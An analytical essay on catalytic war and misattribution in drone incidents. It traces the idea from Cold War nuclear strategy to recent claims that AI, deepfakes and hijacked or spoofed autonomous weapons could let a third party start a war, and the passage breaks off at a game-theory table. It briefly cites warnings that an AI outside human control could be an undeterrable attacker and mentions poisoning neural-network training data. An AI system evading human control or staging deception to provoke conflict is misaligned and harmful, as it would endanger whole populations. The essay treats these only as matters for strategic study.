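# Catalytic Escalation and Uncertain Attribution in Incidents Involving Autonomous Systems

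## Uncrewed weapons, escalation and the question of who did it

A catalytic war is a war between two parties that a third party deliberately sets off. The idea dates from Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons. Drones and other uncrewed weapons give it new relevance because a state hit by one may know what struck it but not who sent it.

Suppose states A and B are in a crisis over a strait, and both have warships there. One night an attack drone hits one of A's frigates and kills eleven sailors. Divers recover an engine and part of a wing, and A's navy recognises a model that B builds, flies and has sold to several other countries. B denies any involvement. A third state, C, has no ships in the strait but would gain a good deal if A and B went to war.

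A is the victim, the state that suffers the incident and must decide whom to blame. If C arranged the strike, C is the catalyst and B is the framed party, the state that wrongly appears responsible. C could have fed false signals to one of B's drones on an ordinary patrol so that it acted on false information (spoofing), taken control of that drone (hijacking), or flown a bought, captured or copied drone of the same model (imitation). But A has no reason to suspect C first. B may have ordered the attack and be lying about it, or B's drone may have malfunctioned.

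Attribution is a judgment, held with some stated degree of confidence, about who is responsible. Mistakes in either direction are harmful. If A retaliates against B for something B didn't do, C gets the war it wanted. But B may be guilty, and if A then holds back, B learns that it can kill eleven sailors and avoid retaliation by denying it.

US senator Ruben Gallego raised a version of this worry in one of six questions to the defense secretary, which his office published in June 2026. He asked whether the department had assessed efforts by adversaries to deliberately cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents. His concern was that the United States might lose its bases and overflight rights in a host country after such an incident. The mechanism is much the same as for provoking a war, but an adversary would need far less to succeed.

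### The parts of an uncrewed system

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon that operates in the air, on water or on land with no one aboard. Its design matters because each main part can fail, give an outsider access, and hold evidence after an incident.

One of B's drones could cross a boundary without anyone intending it if the drone lost its satellite signal for long enough. A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel times of signals from four or more satellites. Those signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a stronger transmitter nearby can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with counterfeits (spoofing). Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Its sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. The small errors add up too, so the estimate drifts, and it drifts faster with cheap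 sensors. Many long-range drones use both systems, with satellite fixes correcting the drift and the inertial unit covering the gaps between fixes.

The command link connects the system to its operator. It may be a direct radio signal, a satellite relay, a mobile-phone network or, on some short-range drones, an optical fibre that unspools behind the aircraft. The link carries orders to the system and sends back video and telemetry (data on the system's status and position). Designers must decide in advance what the system does if the link breaks, for example circle, fly home, land or continue the mission.

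Perception and decision software turns camera, radar or infrared data into a picture of the surroundings and chooses an action. Older software follows if-then rules written by people. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, a study of autonomy and nuclear stability, that such software does well in predictable settings and often badly in new ones. Newer software uses neural networks, which learn from examples. Carefully designed false data can make a neural network misidentify objects with high confidence, and an attacker with access to the training data can teach it errors before it is deployed.

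This software does not all have to be on board. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the programs that fuse sensor feeds and select targets should now count as a weapon system in their own right. If a program ashore chose A's frigate, the weapon's wreckage may contain a set of coordinates but no trace of why they were chosen.

The payload may be a warhead, a camera, a jammer or, in a decoy, a reflector that makes a small drone look large on radar. The memory holds the flight plan, the software and, on many systems, a log of the flight. How much of this data survives depends on the model and on the damage from the warhead.

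The main American policy on these weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines "failure" to include both accidents, such as malfunctions, coding errors and human mistakes, and attacks, such as jamming, spoofing, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain. Grouping them makes sense for an engineer, since all of these stop the weapon from doing its job, but for A, the accidents and the attacks point to different culprits.

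### Remote piloting, pre-programmed flight and autonomy

People use "drone" for machines that work in quite different ways, and the differences affect what an incident can reveal about anyone's intentions.

Under remote piloting, an operator steers the system from elsewhere. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. Operators of its earlier versions flew it most of the way and had to give up control only at the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Its guidance could also keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected if the link dropped, so even this example is not purely remote piloting.

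In pre-programmed flight, an operator enters the route and the target's coordinates before launch, and the weapon flies to those coordinates without checking what is there. The basic Iranian-designed Shahed-136 works this way, although Russia has fitted cameras and data links to some of its versions. Such a weapon can fly a thousand kilometres without human intervention and still not be autonomous in any useful sense.

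An autonomous system selects at least some of its actions from sensor data, without a human command for each. One example is the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as a loitering munition that operates where radio control fails. Just Security reports that it can perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. The description comes from Russia's opponent in the war, so it warrants some caution. The Israeli Harpy could already detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s.

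This meaning of "autonomous" is broader than the Pentagon's. Directive 3000.09 reserves the term for weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that engages only the individual targets or specific groups an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if it can fly itself. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, were autonomous in the broad sense but semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's. Operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and recognise targets by computer vision.

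No definition of autonomous weapons is internationally agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The US definition may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The organisation around these weapons is also changing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that planners had set dates for firming up a new command, two months after the defense secretary proposed it.

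Investigators cannot tell from the hardware alone how autonomously a drone was operating. A wreck may show what the drone was able to do without showing which mode it was in at the time. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that could carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against retreating forces without any data connection to an operator. This led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

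Having a human at the controls does not settle the question of intent either. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators had the final decision to fire, but they trusted an automated radar picture that was wrong. Horowitz and colleagues use the case to illustrate automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine instead of using one's own judgment. If B's drone had an operator, that operator may have approved the strike believing that the frigate was something else.

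### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan and colleagues, 2008), a RAND Corporation study, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation therefore depends partly on perception. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, for example, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation.

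The study distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly, hoping to end up better off. It is inadvertent when a state acts intentionally but doesn't realize that its opponent will see the act as crossing a threshold. It is accidental when the state's leaders never intended the act itself, such as a raid on the wrong city.

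The study's main case of inadvertent escalation is China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950. United Nations forces advanced north without realising that Beijing found this intolerable, and Beijing did not know that its warnings had failed to get through. An example of accidental escalation began on 24 August 1940, when a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

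Escalation can follow an incident that never took place. In August 1964, two days after a real attack by North Vietnamese patrol boats, the American destroyers *Maddox* and *Turner Joy* spent hours defending themselves against a nonexistent second attack. The United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnam.

A catalyst does not fit the scheme well, because the scheme sorts acts by what the state whose forces committed them intended. C's strike on the frigate is deliberate, but C is not a party to the crisis. A sees deliberate escalation by B. B, having done nothing, sees no escalation until A retaliates, which looks to B like an unprovoked attack. Horowitz and colleagues warn that uncrewed platforms carrying nuclear weapons could be hacked or slip out of control, and they list both under accidental or inadvertent escalation. That is reasonable from the platform owner's point of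 view, but a hacker would have acted deliberately.

The usual remedies also fail to address C. Morgan and colleagues recommend deterrence against deliberate escalation, and training, discipline and clear rules of engagement against accidents. But A directs its deterrent threats at B, and B's discipline over its own forces will not stop C from flying a copy of B's drone. Horowitz and colleagues find cases of unintended escalation but know of no war that began by accident. That offers some comfort, but it is much less clear how far it applies to an "accident" that somebody has arranged.

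### Evidence with and without a crew

In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Washington said it was a weather aircraft that had strayed off course, but within a week Moscow disproved this by revealing that it had the pilot alive. Interrogators can ask a captured pilot about his name, nationality and orders, and even a dead pilot may have a uniform and papers. When a drone is shot down, there is no pilot to provide this evidence of who sent it.

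Crews can also report problems as they happen, which matters most during a malfunction. In 2007 a software fault knocked out the navigation and some of the communications of eight American F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. Horowitz and colleagues cite the episode as a warning about complex software. Each aircraft had a pilot who could notice the fault, fly by other means and describe the problem afterwards. A drone with the same fault would send a distress call only if someone had programmed it to. Without that call, people tracking the drone on radar would see only that it was still approaching.

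Uncrewed weapons make an anonymous attack less risky for whoever is behind it. There is no crew to capture, fewer people need to know about the operation, and the launch team can be far away before the weapon arrives. The weapons can also be much cheaper, with estimates of tens of thousands of dollars for a basic Shahed-136, compared with tens of millions for a combat aircraft.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, call an intelligent proxy that nobody can trace the ideal tool for a perfect crime. Their precedents involving human proxies include the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and the Lillehammer affair of 1973, in which Israeli agents killed the wrong man in Norway. Although the paper does not spell this out, both cases support its argument because the human proxies exposed their sponsors. The Cuban government took more than a thousand of the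 invaders prisoner, and Norwegian police arrested several of the agents.

The same paper anticipates that a government could also exploit the absence of a crew after investigators trace a weapon to it, by claiming that the weapon malfunctioned. So when B denies the strike on the frigate or blames a technical fault, A learns very little, because B would say the same if it were guilty.

Uncrewed weapons do leave evidence, so "cannot be traced" is too strong. A one-way drone leaves its wreckage at the target, including its engine, circuit boards and serial numbers, whereas a crewed bomber that completes its attack takes most of the evidence home. The drone's memory may also hold a route or a launch point. Its link to the operator leaves traces in the operator's own records and in any signals that other states' listening posts picked up. Englert and colleagues would also require autonomous machines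 to keep a log, like an airliner's flight recorder, with a digital signature on each entry so that nobody could forge one later.

Still, the engine and wing in the hypothetical show only that B built the drone, which B never disputed. They do not show who launched it, and every part would be genuine even if C had bought the drone from one of B's customers. The fuller records of B's own flights that night are on B's servers. To clear itself, B would have to reveal the workings of a secret weapon to A, which is threatening to attack it, and then persuade A that nobody had altered the records.

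## Catalytic war in Cold War nuclear strategy

Strategists first developed the idea of catalytic war for nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive than the drone that hit A's frigate. If a nuclear bomb had destroyed an American port in 1960, during the Berlin crisis, Washington would have blamed Moscow almost automatically, because the Soviet Union was the only hostile country among the four that had tested nuclear weapons. A third country that wanted the two to fight could have counted on that reaction.

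The Australian political scientist Arthur Lee Burns published a study devoted to the problem, *The Rationale of Catalytic War*, in 1959. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist, warned that a state might one day be rich and skilled enough to have advanced weapons and yet "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". Donald Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1962.

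In the strict sense of "catalytic war", the third party must intend the war and cause it. This excludes wars that the third party sets off by accident and wars that the rivals would have fought that week anyway. Deception is the usual method, but the definition doesn't require it. An outsider could in principle start a war by leaking true information at the right moment.

The term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being changed itself. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* explains that strategists imagined the third party would likewise come through unscathed. The third party also needs two states that already fear each other enough to fight, just as a catalyst works only on a reaction that could happen without it.

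### Ambitious and desperate catalysts

In the journal *Daedalus*, Kahn (1960) listed five ways a nuclear war might begin, in his rough order of probability, with catalytic war last. Accident came first and covered false alarms, mechanical failures and officers acting without orders. Second was what he called the rationality of irrationality, in which each side commits itself to standing firm because it expects the other to give way, and neither does. Third was war by calculation, in which a government studies its options and judges war the least bad. Fourth was escalation, in which a smaller crisis grows until it triggers one of the other kinds.

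Kahn ranked catalytic war last but did not entirely dismiss it. He thought all five possibilities improbable, and said it would be hard to convince him that the risk of accidental war was above one in ten a year. But he also called a risk of one in a hundred a year unsatisfactory, with good reason, since at that rate the chance of at least one war in fifty years is about 40 per cent.

Kahn described two kinds of catalyst. Most discussions had the ambitious kind in mind, in which the world's third, fourth or fifth power gets the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Kahn did not find this very plausible. He took more seriously a desperate country with a problem that only a larger war could solve. India, losing a war against China, might try to induce the United States to strike China and Russia, and by then it would not much care how. Or China, under pressure over Taiwan,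 might tell Moscow that it was going to attack the United States the next day and that the Russians might as well join in, because the Americans would hit them regardless. The Chinese scheme involves no disguise, since Moscow would know who was drawing it into the war.

Kahn also suggested a wider definition, under which any country that uses military or diplomatic power to draw larger ones into a conflict is a catalyst. By this definition, the First World War was a catalytic war set off by Serbia and Austria. The definition seems too wide to be very useful, because small states often ask larger ones for help, and Russia and Germany knew in July 1914 that they were joining a quarrel between Austria and Serbia.

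Other analysts left catalytic war off their lists. *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (Allen, Gastil and colleagues, 1963) drew on polls in which Kahn and several others asked American analysts how a thermonuclear war was most likely to start. The typical answer had six entries, pairing two settings (a very tense crisis and normal times) with three openings (inadvertent war, a calculated Soviet strike and a calculated American one). None involved a third country, though this doesn't prove that the analysts had ruled one out. They would probably have filed a war that somebody tricked Washington into starting under "inadvertent", much as later writers on uncrewed weapons list hacking under accidental escalation.

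The same analysts ranked all three crisis routes above all three normal-time routes, and a catalyst is also most likely to succeed during a crisis. Yet Allen and colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of professional attention in the 1950s had gone to a Soviet strike out of the blue, which ranked fifth.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

Catalytic war mattered to these writers largely because of what they called the Nth-country problem, the prospect that one country after another would acquire the bomb. Kahn called the fear of catalytic war a major reason some people opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to "ambitious" powers. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency in the 1960s, worried more about desperation, warning in Time's *Nuclear Proliferation* that some new nuclear states might have relatively little to lose if somebody used the weapons.

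The number of possible plots grows much faster than the number of nuclear states. With four nuclear states, each could try to set two of the other three against each other, which makes twelve combinations. With nine, the number today, there are 252. Britain, for example, has no conceivable reason to start a war between France and India, and most of the other combinations are just as implausible, but one plausible combination is enough to create the danger.

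More nuclear states also meant more doubt about where a bomb had come from. The plot of Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) depends on a mistake about who launched an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling used the novel as an example in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), where he complained that novelists had explained the outbreak of nuclear war more explicitly than analysts had. In his retelling, Albania bombs Naples and a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv. Britain and the United States make threatening gestures at Cairo, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. In the novel, the Americans blame the wrong country because Egypt's bombers are Soviet-made. Egypt was pursuing its own quarrel, so the story is one of misattribution without a catalyst, though a catalyst could have bought the same aircraft to cause this mistake deliberately.

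The spread of nuclear weapons can also hinder a catalyst. When the Soviet Union was the only hostile nuclear power, it was the obvious suspect in any unexplained explosion. Each additional suspect weakens that inference and gives a president a reason to wait for evidence. By this reasoning, the most dangerous catalyst would have been a country with a secret bomb, because nobody would have suspected it.

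### Accidents, proxies, allies and pretexts

Nobody intends an accidental war. On 24 November 1961 the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, lost contact with its early-warning radars and put crews on alert. The cause was an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller expected the danger of such a war to grow as fast as the number of weapons. A false alarm and a faked one may look identical to the officer on duty, so many of the same precautions work against both. They differ in timing, because a third party trying to provoke a war can wait for the most dangerous moment, whereas a motor is as likely to overheat in a quiet week as in a tense one.

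In a proxy war, a state fights its rival through an armed group that it supports. When the United States armed Afghan fighters against the Soviet army in the 1980s, it wanted the Soviets to lose in Afghanistan, not to start a war between them and another country. A catalyst might well hire a proxy to stage the incident, but it wants a war between other states that neither it nor the proxy has to fight.

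An ally that draws its patron into a war is harder to classify. Time used "catalytic" for this case, a nuclear strike by a small power to force a bigger one to defend it, and Kahn's example of a losing India is close to it. But such an ally is normally already fighting its own war, and the patron knows whom it is being asked to help and can refuse. The case becomes catalytic in the strict sense if the ally fakes an attack on the patron, so that the patron thinks it is defending itself.

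A government that stages an attack on itself or its own forces already wants a war and lacks only an excuse. American military planners proposed a similar scheme in 1962, Operation Northwoods, which would have staged incidents and blamed them on Cuba. Such a plot needs only two countries and mainly has to deceive the government's own public and allies, whereas an outside catalyst has to deceive the government it wants to draw into war.

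### Narang's "catalytic posture"

The political scientist Vipin Narang has given "catalytic" a different meaning, now common in writing on nuclear strategy. In *Posturing for Peace*, Narang (2009) sorts regional powers' nuclear postures, or how they plan to use their nuclear weapons, into three types. Under assured retaliation, a state plans to hit back after a major attack on it. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons early to stop a stronger conventional army. Under a catalytic posture, it relies on its nuclear weapons mainly to make a powerful friendly state intervene.

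South Africa's plan is an example of a catalytic strategy. At first, the government would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons. If a serious military threat developed, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps other Western governments that it had them. If they still did nothing, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one. The government hoped the prospect of nuclear use would alarm Washington enough to make it step in, whatever it thought of South Africa.

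Israel and Pakistan also began with catalytic postures, according to Arms Control Wonk's (2015) summary of Narang's findings. Pakistan changed to asymmetric escalation in 1998. In Narang's theory, a state adopts the catalytic posture when it has a reliable patron, but critics have questioned what he means by "reliable". In a discussion of his 2014 book, *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), Andrew Coe points out that Narang put the chance of American help for South Africa at perhaps only slightly above zero. Coe argues that by this standard China and India also had reliable patrons. He also reads Narang's case studies as showing that Israel's catalytic posture failed to deter quite serious attacks.

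A state with a catalytic posture wants its patron to know who is making the threat, whereas a catalyst in the older sense has good reason to hide its role, so the shared word is misleading. Their aims usually differ too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Pakistan's nuclear signals in crises with India are meant partly to move third parties to de-escalate on terms Pakistan can accept. That is close to the opposite of starting a war between two other countries. NDTV's opinion article *Munir's Nuclear Threats Are a Bid to Involve US* applies the catalytic label to recent threats by Pakistan's army chief, though Narang no longer puts Pakistan in that category from 1998 onward.

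The two meanings overlap because a patron that steps in to protect its client may end up facing the other side's patron. This happened in October 1973, when the United States raised the alert level of its forces after Moscow threatened to intervene in the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The superpowers were in danger of fighting each other even though no deception was involved.

### Why strategists doubted that it would work

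*'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) revives the Cold War idea of catalytic war, which it says many regarded as unworkable. One reason was that hardly anyone had the means, since a catalyst needed a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it without revealing its origin. A bomber might be shot down with its crew, and radar could trace a ballistic missile back towards its launch site. A bomb hidden in a ship would have been harder to trace, but the catalyst would still have needed a bomb. This objection depended heavily on the technology of the time because it assumed that starting the war required a weapon few countries could make.

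Kahn's more important reason was that he expected both superpowers to adopt slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. He thought a third country that tried hard enough might still succeed, but that doing so would be much harder than people imagined.

Schelling argued that accidents do not cause wars, because somebody still has to decide to fight, and he treated deliberate mischief the same way. Haste makes that decision dangerous. A government can wait for better evidence if it gains nothing by striking an hour before its enemy and loses nothing by striking an hour after. But if whoever strikes first will destroy the other side's weapons, waiting may look more reckless than attacking.

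In 1960 the slow-reacting forces did not yet fully exist. Kahn considered a case in which the Soviet Union secretly had 300 missiles to fire at the roughly fifty home bases of the American bomber force, six for each base. If each missile had an even chance of working, a base would survive only when all six failed, which is one chance in 64. Kahn concluded that the odds of losing every base were better than even. His numbers give about 45 per cent, but the difference hardly affects his argument. A president who believed such figures, and who had just lost a city to an unknown attacker, could not comfortably spend a week on an investigation.

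Missile submarines and hardened silos changed this during the 1960s. An enemy could not find and destroy all the submarines at once, so the United States no longer risked losing its ability to strike if it waited. This was probably the strongest of the Cold War objections, but it applies only to a country that has such forces and whose leaders trust them to survive.

The framed party also has to wait. Kahn imagined an American submarine accidentally firing its missiles at the United States. Even if its commander reported the mistake before the missiles landed, the Soviets might see the explosions, fear that Washington was about to blame them, and attack first. American leaders, guessing this, might attack before the Soviets did. A catalyst could set off the same sequence without fooling the victim, by convincing the framed party that the victim had been fooled.

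That was one argument for better communication, which should let the two governments clear up a misunderstanding before anyone acted on it. They had no direct line in 1960. During the Cuban missile crisis two years later, one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and in June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a teleprinter link, the "hotline". Kahn had already called for measures to help the sides communicate and persuade each other, and to "make waiting safe". But a faster line does not make a denial more believable. Moscow would have denied bombing an American port whether or not it had done so, and B faces the same difficulty over the frigate. The line would help more if Moscow used it to offer something a guilty government would be reluctant to give, such as access to its records or a halt to its military preparations.

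The remaining objection was that a catalyst would be gambling with its own survival. If either superpower discovered what it had done, it could expect annihilation, and Kahn found it hard to believe that a government could make such a decision and carry it out. He gave no formula, but the gamble can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the incident leads to the war the catalyst wants, *G* the gain from that war, *d* the chance of discovery and *L* the loss that discovery would bring. The plot is worth trying only if

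*p* × *G* > *d* × *L*.

Suppose that an ambitious catalyst would lose twenty times as much from discovery as it hoped to gain from the plot. Even a 5 per cent risk of discovery would then rule the plot out, because the plot would have to be certain to work just to break even. If the victim takes time to investigate, the plot becomes less likely to succeed (lower *p*) and more likely to be discovered (higher *d*).

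The calculation is different for a desperate state. If it is about to lose a war anyway, its loss from discovery may be only twice what it stands to gain. With the same 5 per cent risk of discovery, the plot is worth attempting if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of working. This fits Kahn's judgment that a desperate state was the more likely catalyst, and it suggests that threats of ruin are least effective against the states with the strongest motive.

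No catalytic nuclear war ever happened, as the Modern War Institute article notes. This is only weak evidence for the sceptics, because few governments have ever had both a nuclear weapon and a reason to want two other nuclear powers at war. The chance of discovery depended on technology more than the other numbers in the inequality did, because nuclear weapons were rare and every country known to have them was an obvious suspect.

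## The argument that autonomous systems make catalytic war easier

Writers who now take catalytic war seriously think far more actors have the means to start one than during the Cold War. Many states and some armed groups can buy, copy or hack an uncrewed weapon, and the catalyst doesn't need nuclear weapons if the two rivals have them. The argument has five premises, and the plot fails if any one of them is false. Here are the premises as they apply to the attack on A's frigate, each with the strongest objection to it.

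1. A third party wants the war. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state watching tension rise between two of its nuclear-armed adversaries might expect to gain by turning them on each other. But C would have to live with the results, which could include closed sea lanes, refugees and fallout. A government may enjoy its rivals' quarrel without wanting it to become a war.

2. C can stage a convincing incident. It might spoof or hijack one of B's drones, or fly a copy. If A and B were already fighting a limited war, Horowitz and colleagues add, a third party could hack one side's autonomous weapon and send it against targets that side had so far spared. However, autonomy can also get in C's way. A drone that needs no orders in flight may have no command link for an outsider to take over, so C would have to deceive its sensors or tamper with its software beforehand.

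3. The evidence points to the wrong state. The wreckage already points A towards B, and Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI-generated disinformation could further obscure who carried out an attack. But wreckage alone is weak evidence, and A may also have radar tracks, intercepted messages and informers. C has to fool all of them or hope that A ignores them.

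4. A acts before anyone corrects the mistake. During heavy fighting, Horowitz and colleagues point out, the victim might have very little time to work out where an attack came from, and unfamiliarity with autonomous systems would make this harder. Yet losing one frigate does not force A to retaliate that night. The same authors think automated analysis of sensor data could even buy leaders time, by showing them more clearly what an opponent's forces are doing.

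5. A's response grows into a war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars might draw in great powers, gives three reasons for doubt. Deniable proxies may slow escalation, the superpowers calmed dangerous crises during the Cold War, and AI may help governments manage crises as much as it hinders them. The study still rates AI in these smaller wars as somewhat likely to raise the risk of a great-power conflict, partly because Cold War leaders had hours to decide and channels for talking that they had built up over decades.

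Uncrewed weapons mainly strengthen the argument's claims that an incident could be staged and that the wrong party could be blamed for it. They give much less support to the claims that anyone wants a catalytic war, or that a government would start a war over a single incident.

### Johnson's case for catalytic nuclear war

James Johnson, a strategic studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen, has done the most to revive the idea. In the 2021 article, he argues that provoking two nuclear powers is becoming a more accessible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a "dirty bomb". In his view, the catalyst can be a state without nuclear weapons, a terrorist group or hackers working for a government. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of Johnson's later book, describes such actors as using AI to exploit the arsenals of nuclear-armed states.

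Johnson's essay for the Modern War Institute, which summarises the article, describes two main technical routes to catalytic war. One is a cyber-attack on the satellites, radars and communications that warn a government of a nuclear attack and carry its orders. Submarines, for example, are exposed to malicious software while they are under construction or in dock. Johnson accepts that less sophisticated groups probably cannot carry out such attacks at present, but he expects AI to make them easier. The other route is to manipulate the information that leaders see, through forged video, automated social media accounts and false reports.

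Three fictional scenarios show how this might work. In the first, a non-state group runs a cyber operation against two rival states. Each blames the other, and one strikes first because it expects an attack. In the second, a third party floods social media with fake satellite images of a state's mobile nuclear launchers on the move. The state's rival can't check the images with confidence and launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike. In the third, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated video) of a rival's commanders planning an attack. The hackers leak it into the intelligence systems of the supposed target, which strikes first.

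None of these catalysts involves a drone or any other weapon. Johnson names drones among the technologies that make catalytic war easier, and NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* describes a seminar at which he discussed drone swarms attacking military assets. But his account relies almost entirely on disinformation and hacking, so it gives only indirect support to the claim that autonomous weapons make catalytic war easier. Horowitz and colleagues support that claim more directly, though in a single paragraph with no real-world example.

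Johnson's best real example is a 2016 hoax in which the website AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and the Israeli defence ministry then said the report was false. It is alarming that a crude forgery fooled a senior minister in a nuclear-armed government, but his response went no further than a tweet, and a denial was enough to end the matter.

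A drone strike would be harder to undo. Israel could show that it had made no threat, and Pakistan had lost nothing in the meantime. After B denied responsibility, A's eleven sailors would still be dead, and A would still need someone to blame. A catalyst might therefore do best to create the crisis with a real attack and use forged messages to frame another state.

The other half of Johnson's argument is psychological. People short of time and overloaded with data tend to judge quickly and see what they expect. In a crisis they expect the worst of their rival, so a catalyst may need to add only a little evidence to an existing suspicion. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a nuclear power would attack on the strength of social media images when it has its own satellites and spies. Johnson acknowledges that his second scenario could end differently if software detected the forgery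 or the accused state reassured its rival.

Third parties play a smaller role in Johnson's later scenarios. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) imagines a "flash war" that begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. Deepfakes and false-flag operations inflame the crisis, but Johnson does not name anyone behind them. American and Chinese decision-support software then interprets each side's precautions as preparations for an attack, and within an hour and a half the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025) has two Taiwan scenarios, one that reworks the collision and one that starts with a Chinese invasion. In both, the machines' misinterpretations cause the escalation without any catalyst. A third party could exploit the same weaknesses, but these scenarios suggest that escalation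 might not require one.

In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), Johnson lists catalytic escalation among several risks and describes his arguments as mostly deductive because there is so little data on nuclear escalation. That is a fair description, and it also applies to his critics' arguments.

Other writers extend the worry to new kinds of actor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Johnson's book in warning that far more capable AI could enable broad deception, including by third parties. In a fictional scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executives of a robotics company secretly launch a cyber-attack on their own government, partly to make it more prepared to fight a foreign adversary, but the government traces the attack to them. An AI system might in principle be the catalyst itself.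 Generous and colleagues warn that an AI outside human control could be an attacker that no threat would deter, though they do not describe such an AI setting two states against each other.

### Whether human control would stop it

Many people's first objection is that no government will let a machine start a nuclear war. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes this case. An opponent could manipulate the data that an AI system relies on, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that humans should keep control of them. The commentary's main argument is that leaders do not like to give up power, and the power to start a nuclear war is the greatest they have. A study of more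 than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for making nuclear decisions.

Johnson largely agrees. His 2022 and 2023 essays both describe a consensus among nuclear-armed states against handing launch decisions to machines, though he thinks it may not last. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, and it has little bearing on catalytic war, because even if human control prevents a forged signal from launching missiles by itself, a president who believes the signal can still order a launch.

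The AI Frontiers commentary similarly warns that deception and speed are making people more likely to choose war. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online. Warning systems have traditionally given leaders about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten minutes because sensors detect them later. Leaders under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, but leaders had time to discard them.

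The pledges also cover only nuclear weapons. If A retaliates for the frigate by bombing B's naval base, neither the American law nor the agreement between Biden and Xi applies. Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce a collection of articles on how existing AI could influence a state's decision on whether to go to war at all, which arises in far more situations than the decision to use nuclear weapons.

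Human control is still worth having because it gives someone the chance to ask whether a report is true. Kahn hoped for this kind of pause before a final decision. It helps most when that person has time and a source of information that the catalyst has not corrupted.

### A model of provocation

Both Johnson and his critics assume that a catalyst has to deceive its victim. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, uses game theory to show that a provocateur can sometimes succeed even when everyone knows who it is.

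The argument starts with a situation Schelling described, retold in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012). A homeowner hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants a gunfight, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

In the model, the leaders of two rival countries simultaneously choose whether to be hawkish or dovish. Being hawkish could mean moving troops to a border, arming or attacking. The table shows one leader's payoff.

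| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is hawkish | −*c* | *a* − *c* |
| Leader is dovish | −*h* | 0 |

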